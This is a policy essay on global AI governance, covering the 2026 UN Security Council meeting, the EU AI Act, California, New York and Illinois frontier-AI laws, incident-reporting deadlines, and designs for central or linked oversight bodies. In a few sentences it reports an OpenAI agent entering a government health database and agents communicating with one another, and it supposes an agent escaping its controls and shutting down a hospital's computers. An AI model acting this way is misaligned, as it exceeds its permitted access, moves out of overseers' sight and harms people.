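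The company heads who spoke at the UN meeting wanted more international control than some of the governments did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman called for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to assess and verify what models can do. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

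Most of these requests do not need the Council's power to compel. Regulators could agree on a reporting form by themselves, for example. Verification does need that power, because someone has to let inspectors in, and Amodei's own government showed no interest in doing so.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said concerns about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. This was settled policy, and he had told the Council much the same a year earlier, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

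The American objection is partly about who would vote. In most UN bodies each country has one vote, so countries with no frontier developers could outvote the country with the most. American voters could not remove officials who slowed down American companies. Other countries can answer that they suffer the consequences of American AI without having a vote in Washington. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The US government accepts some cooperation, including the incident channel with China and the international network that tests models, but it rejects a body with authority over the United States.

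The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China's government called for shared global governance. But WAICO, the organisation China designed, cannot inspect anyone. SESEC traces it to a 2023 Chinese initiative that put respect for national sovereignty among its main principles. Although Beijing wants more international institutions and Washington wants fewer, neither government offered to let an international body into its companies' laboratories.

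Britain's position is between theirs. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the heads of AI companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier development. But it works by consensus and cannot pass laws, and its members can change their minds. In 2021 G20 leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies, and dozens of countries wrote it into law. Trump rejected the deal when he returned to office, and in January 2026 the countries involved agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from its main parts. A common AI standard could also end up exempting the companies that matter most.

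### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

These governments might accept the framework and one-year deadline that Guterres asked for in November at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He left the framework's legal form open, so it could be a treaty, a General Assembly resolution or a set of voluntary commitments like those in the September statement from 21 countries.

A binding treaty by November 2027 is unlikely, given how long other treaties have taken. A resolution is realistic, because the General Assembly can pass one by majority and no state can veto it. Such resolutions do not bind governments, but they can create bodies such as the scientific panel or start treaty negotiations. The timing has some advantages, since the panel's first full report and Britain's G20 presidency both fall in 2027. But Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard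 to press for the framework.

### Laws a steward would have to connect

While diplomats discuss a framework, laws already require some companies to report incidents and publish safety plans. A steward would have to work within these laws or persuade legislatures to change them.

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

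The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and deciding who gets welfare benefits, were due to start in the same month. In May 2026 negotiators for the EU's parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027. So the EU currently supervises the makers of the largest models more closely than the agencies that use them.

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, though some of California's requirements also apply to smaller developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start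 of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue $300 million, which is 300 times New York's maximum for a first violation. The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. The European deadlines below come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show they are following the Act.

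| Law | Deadline for an initial report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under its code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

A company can cope with different deadlines by meeting the shortest one, but different definitions are harder to deal with. The EU counts serious harm to a person's health or fundamental rights. California's definition mostly covers catastrophes (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage), deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. Bengio's request for a common definition is important because a steward that added up reports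 from the EU and California would be counting different things.

California's law lets the state's emergency office accept a report that a developer files under a federal law, if the federal requirements are at least as strict. Legislatures could extend this approach so that one report satisfied New York, California and the EU.

The laws also limit who may see a report. California keeps incident reports out of public records but lets officials share them with the federal government and state agencies. Its law does not mention foreign authorities. The EU may share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with it. A steward could start as an arrangement between such regulators without a new treaty. But both laws would probably need amendments before a separate international body could read the reports.

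The US constitution also forbids American states to make treaties, and some of their other agreements with foreign governments need the consent of Congress. They can still cooperate informally. California and the Canadian province of Quebec have linked their markets for carbon permits since 2014, and in 2020 a federal court rejected the Trump administration's challenge to the link. But the states' AI laws could be overturned. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Congress could also override them altogether, and a steward that relied on California and New York for its information could lose it if Congress did so.

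Many countries have no comparable law on frontier developers, so a steward would receive nothing from them even if every existing regulator cooperated.

### Four legal systems and one accident

To apply these laws to the four-country case, suppose that the company in country A is Californian and sells its products in the EU, the data centre in B is in Norway, the university in C is Canadian and the agency in D handles welfare payments in Portugal. The company used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the original model. On Monday 1 March 2027, the company learns that the university's version has wrongly stopped payments to ten thousand families.

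The company would not have to report this in California, because nobody died and the damage is far below a billion dollars. In the EU it might have to report a breach of fundamental rights within 15 days, but it could argue that the university's changes caused the fault. The university is unlikely to count as the developer under EU guidance, which generally requires a modification to use at least a third of the original model's training compute. The university's week on 64 chips used less than a two-thousandth of that. The Portuguese agency knows most about what happened, but the AI Act's duty to report such an incident would not apply to it until December.

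Now suppose the agency runs the model as an agent, which escapes its controls and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If the incident meets all three definitions, the company would owe the EU its first report by Wednesday 3 March if the disruption was severe enough, and otherwise by 11 March because of the death. It would owe New York a report by Thursday 4 March. California's would be due by 16 March, or sooner if other patients were in danger.

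In 2028 an auditor under Illinois's law could check whether the company was following its own safety framework, possibly including its rules for releasing weights. The auditor would have no right to question the university or the agency. None of the four countries belongs to WAICO. If neither the company nor any of the regulators chose to tell an international steward about the death, the steward might first read about it in California's yearly summary of incidents, which would not name the model.

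## One central body or several linked ones

After the death in Portugal, regulators in Brussels, New York and California could each hold a report on the same failure without knowing that the others had one too. Governments could put one body in charge of all the reports, or keep the regulators independent and connect them. Scholars have debated this choice for decades, mostly in the context of trade and the environment.

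### Six considerations from older treaties

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used that history to judge proposals for AI. They defined centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) holds most of the common rules on trade, whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. They thought two considerations favoured a central body, two counted against it, and two depended on its design.

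One argument for a central body is its political power. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. Environmental treaties have no comparable central body, and some have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

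The HFC example applies well to AI, because a rule that solves one AI problem can easily worsen another. A privacy regulator may make a company delete the logs that an accident investigator needs. The WTO example is weaker, because the WTO's power came from its members, above all the United States. The WTO has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. An AI body would depend on the United States even more.

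One central body also requires less money and staff time to take part in than several do. Environmental lawyers speak of "treaty congestion" because governments have to send delegates and reports to so many places. AI governance is heading the same way, and a ministry with two AI specialists can't follow every forum, while a company like Google can. A single forum can still be hard to enter. At a workshop described in Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, some participants complained that small organisations and campaign groups have little access to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes global standards.

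Central bodies, however, are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. The later talks also covered many more subjects, but so would talks on a general AI body. Talks of that length ending in December 2026 would have begun in May 2019, three and a half years before ChatGPT was released.

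Once it exists, a central body may also be brittle, meaning that it fails to adapt or falls under the influence of the companies it oversees. Critics accused the World Health Organization of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. A single body is easier to lobby than several, but having several is only a partial defence because a large company, unlike a charity, can afford to lobby them all.

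Strict rules also keep members out. Negotiators left most of the 2015 Paris Agreement's targets voluntary so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States has since left the agreement twice despite this concession. Cihon and colleagues mention a more hopeful case, the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a small American-led climate group. Some scholars think it helped by winning voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time, did not bind. Keohane and Victor (2010) are more doubtful in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, noting that parts of the Bush administration opposed any effort to limit warming, so few people found the group's offers credible.

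The conflict between strict rules and wide membership may be even sharper for AI. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen international AI initiatives. Those that admit only countries with shared values concentrate on rights and safety, while those open to every state emphasise development and sovereignty more. Because their priorities differ, softer wording alone would not be enough to merge the two groups.

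Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the desired result. Its effect depends on who does it. Rich countries moved intellectual property from the UN's trade and development body to a specialised agency and then into the WTO, over poorer countries' protests. But campaigners against landmines changed forum when UN weapons talks stalled, and they won a ban in 1997.

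Governments have already sought out the AI forums that suit them. In 2019 the United States blocked a Canadian and French plan at the G7 for an international AI panel, and the talks moved to the OECD. China has since proposed WAICO, which would give governments a rival forum once its founding agreement comes into force. The landmine example applies less well to frontier AI. The ban did a lot of good without the United States, Russia or China because many other countries had mines to destroy, but a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would cover very few developers.

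It is also unclear whether one body or several would coordinate policy better. A single body can keep rules consistent, but separate bodies sometimes converge on their own. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many smaller deals became the World Trade Organization in 1995, but this took nearly half a century, which is far too long for AI.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering "a set of coherent issues" could help, but that a bad one might be worse than fragmentation if governments could not replace it. They recommended monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps, and using that evidence to decide whether to centralise.

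### Police departments and climate treaties

Supporters of separate bodies often start from research on American cities. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2010) describes how she and her colleagues tested a view many scholars held in the 1950s, that a metropolitan area with dozens of governments must be chaotic. They compared police departments in similar neighbourhoods and never found a large department that served residents better than smaller ones nearby. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, they found that departments rarely duplicated a service for the same residents.

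Ostrom called such an arrangement polycentric governance, in which several independent centres adjust to one another with no single authority over them. She argued that it could also help with climate change, because many actions that cut emissions benefit the people who take them. A family that insulates its house saves on heating even if nobody else does. But she did not think small units were enough and still wanted a global treaty.

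Her argument applies well to the use of AI, because a hospital that tests a diagnostic tool protects its own patients, and other hospitals can learn from the results. It applies less well to frontier training, because agents that escape from one company's tests can break into another company's systems, whereas a bad police department mostly harms its own district.

Robert Keohane and David Victor make a related argument about climate change institutions, which they call a regime complex, meaning a loosely linked set with no overall hierarchy. They expect a single comprehensive institution only where nearly all the most powerful states want similar things. Where those states differ, separate agreements can suit different countries and change at different speeds. Keohane and Victor accept that an ideal global body would work better than a regime complex, but they argue that the fair comparison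 is with whatever body governments would actually agree to.

Their main example is Kyoto's system of credits for cutting emissions in developing countries, which had no rival. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds of the credits or more did not represent real cuts, yet governments found the system very hard to reform. Ostrom uses the same system to illustrate the dangers of scattered projects, citing a study of 93 projects that found most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge. So poor checking may have been more to blame than the number of institutions, and an AI steward could make the same mistake whether it was one body or several.

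### Whether AI's scattered bodies coordinate

Ostrom, Keohane and Victor suggest four conditions under which separate bodies can work as a system:

- Each body knows what the others are doing.
- Their rules fit together, or they have a way to settle conflicts.
- Each trusts the others to do their share, usually because it can check.
- They can deny some benefit to anyone who refuses to contribute.

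AI's institutions partly meet the first condition. The number of governance documents alone makes it hard to meet. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) set out to classify more than 950 of them in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. Guey and colleagues cite an inventory showing that over a hundred international institutions divide the work only weakly by function. This suggests a good deal of duplication, though some overlap is useful if one body fails.

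Several organisations are trying to make AI governance frameworks easier to keep track of. Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, published with Microsoft, offers three tools. The "Stack" ranks texts from broad declarations down to technical standards, the "Map" plots them by subject, and "Anchors and Hooks" shows which texts build on which. The participants at the Brookings workshop wanted the tools kept up to date, because the rules can change within a week. They also suggested tables showing companies where compliance with one framework largely satisfies another. These tables would save companies work, but neither they nor the three tools track what developers do.

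Mapping has also exposed gaps. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* lists the risks that the documents cover least, including those from several AI agents acting together. That gap looked worse in 2026, when OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate with one another. Many countries were also left out of international efforts. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN count in which only seven states belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives and about a hundred belonged to none. The UN Scientific Panel and Dialogue have since connected every country to at least one forum, but some countries that can send a delegate to Geneva may still have no one at home to investigate an accident.

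The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries as building incompatible rules. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding studied 714 documents from the UN, the OECD, the WTO and NATO, up to March 2024, and found that the four organisations' approaches complement one another. These findings can both be right, because the Council is describing laws, while the organisations' documents mostly state aims.

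AI laws differ more often than they contradict each other, and common definitions of an incident would solve much of the problem. But CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds that governments disagree about whether global harmonisation is desirable, so a technical fix like this may not be enough.

The last two conditions are mostly unmet at the frontier. The international network of AI institutes has run joint tests, which builds some trust among its members, but China is not a member. Neither the US nor China lets the other check its developers. Governments can withhold chips or market access from a country that refuses to contribute, but they can't withhold an open-weight model. So separate AI bodies can probably coordinate definitions and tests by themselves, but there is very little sign that they could coordinate restraint.

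### Recent arguments on each side

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that consolidation is premature. They want a "network of networks" like the internet, which has no central governing body and can reroute traffic when one part fails. Several forums can try different rules at once, and governments can copy what works. They concede that the internet also spread harmful information and that engineers had to add much of its security later. Similar weaknesses in AI governance would matter a lot if an early AI failure could be severe.

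Others defend separate bodies as the only realistic choice. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) recommend strengthening the existing "weak" regime complex, because poorly functioning institutions and rivalry between states obstruct anything more ambitious. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) points to regional forums that cover 62% of the world's economy and adapt shared safety aims to local needs.

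Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN AI Advisory Body, finds such accounts too hopeful. A handful of companies decide what to build and when to release it, and a variety of forums doesn't change that. He thinks the most serious gap is the lack of red lines against AI that people could not control or contain. He doesn't expect governments to fill it soon, because they have usually created major international institutions after a disaster. The Montreal Protocol is his main example of faster action.

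*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts that overlapping institutions govern commercial AI reasonably well, but argues that rival blocs shape strategic and military AI. That rivalry counts against a network of regulators for military systems, but equally against a central body, since the rivals would have to agree to either.

Supporters of centralisation have also moved towards combining central and national control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of any training run above a compute threshold. All members would follow the same rule, but a network of national AI safety institutes, each working for its own government, would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

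### A hub, a club and a single-function body

Three designs fall between one general authority and a loose collection of regulators.

A hub is a central office that collects information from independent regulators, puts it into a common format and passes it to those entitled to see it. It cannot give orders, and each regulator keeps its own rules. Medicine has had a hub since 1968, when ten countries began pooling reports of suspected side effects after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects. An office in Uppsala, Sweden, now runs the database of reports, and more than 150 countries take part. The pooled reports can reveal a reaction too rare for any one country to notice, but national regulators decide whether to withdraw the drug.

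A hub also saves a great deal of negotiation. If *n* regulators each sign an agreement with every other, they need

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements

Twenty regulators would need 190 agreements to link every pair, or 20 if each signed only with the hub. In the Portuguese case, a hub could have matched the three reports and warned other users of the model, but it couldn't have acted if nobody had reported the death.

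A club is a small group of countries that accept strict rules, share a benefit that outsiders don't get, and admit any country that meets the published conditions. Keohane and Victor describe how compliance with rules against oil pollution from ships rose sharply once members could bar offending ships from major ports. An AI club might offer members easier access to its markets or chips. If Portugal, Norway and Canada had belonged to one that required public agencies to report serious AI failures, the welfare agency would have had to report the hospital's shutdown.

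An AI club has to be open in practice to any country whose regulation meets its standards. Kazakhstan tried for more than a decade to join the countries with emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol so that it could trade credits, but the protocol's procedures kept it out. If an AI club admitted countries for their political values rather than for how they regulate AI, the excluded countries would have good reason to join a rival. A club without the United States or China would also have to influence most frontier developers from outside, through access to its market.

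A single-function body has final authority over one task and no other. The network that monitors nuclear tests comes close. The test ban treaty that the US Senate rejected in 1999 is still not in force, but the network's roughly 300 stations already operate and have detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The network establishes what happened, and governments decide how to respond. An AI equivalent could investigate accidents or verify large training runs. It would be harder to set up because a training run, unlike a nuclear explosion, can't be detected by seismic stations in other countries, so members would have to grant access.

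In the Portuguese case, an international accident investigator could have questioned the company, the university and the agency if their governments had agreed in advance, but it would have had no say in who receives welfare payments. This narrow remit is the design's main attraction, because a government can accept such a body without accepting anyone else's ethics. The main danger is that problems fall between the bodies' tasks, as HFCs did between the ozone and climate treaties.

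### Which powers to centralise

Governments could combine these designs and treat each of a steward's five powers differently.

| Power | For holding it centrally | For spreading it | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report and convene | One office can see patterns across countries, and small countries have fewer meetings to attend | Several panels can correct each other, and no government can silence them all | Whether separate bodies use the same definitions and pass on their reports |
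| Set standards | Companies run one set of tests, and buyers can compare the results | Countries can try different rules and keep their own values | Whether the standard measures something or settles a question of values |
| Inspect | Rivals may trust a joint team more than each other's inspectors, and companies show their secrets to fewer people | National inspectors already have legal access, and a leak from one exposes less | Whether the United States and China would both admit the team and accept its findings |
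| Penalise | The same offence gets the same penalty, so developers gain nothing by moving | National courts can already enforce penalties, and companies can appeal to them | Whether members would enforce a ruling against their own leading companies |
| Build AI | Countries share the cost, and developers have less reason to race | Independent developers can expose each other's mistakes, and no one group holds all the power | Whether people outside the project could inspect it and stop it |

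The case for a central body is clearest for reporting, where a shared form requires little of countries and the conditions for cooperation are closest to being met. For standards, I would separate the two kinds of question in the table. Testers in every country can use the same method to measure how often a model invents facts, while each country decides whether its police may use facial recognition.

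Inspection by a central team makes sense only if the two leading AI states accept it, and neither has offered to. Penalties are harder, because a central body would need those states to punish their own companies. Governments also have to consider how easily they could undo a mistake. They could close a failed reporting hub and go back to exchanging reports directly, but if they had shut down every other frontier developer to make way for a single project and it failed, nobody would be ready to replace it.
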